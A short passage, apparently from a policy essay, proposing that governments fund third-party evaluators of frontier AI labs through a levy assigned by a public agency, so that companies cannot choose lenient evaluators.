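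A government could avoid this problem by charging every frontier company a fee and using the money to pay evaluators whom a public agency assigns. The companies would still bear the cost, but they couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or stop paying a harsh one. The agency would need enough expertise to judge the evaluators' work, and protection from politicians who wanted to reward or punish a particular lab.
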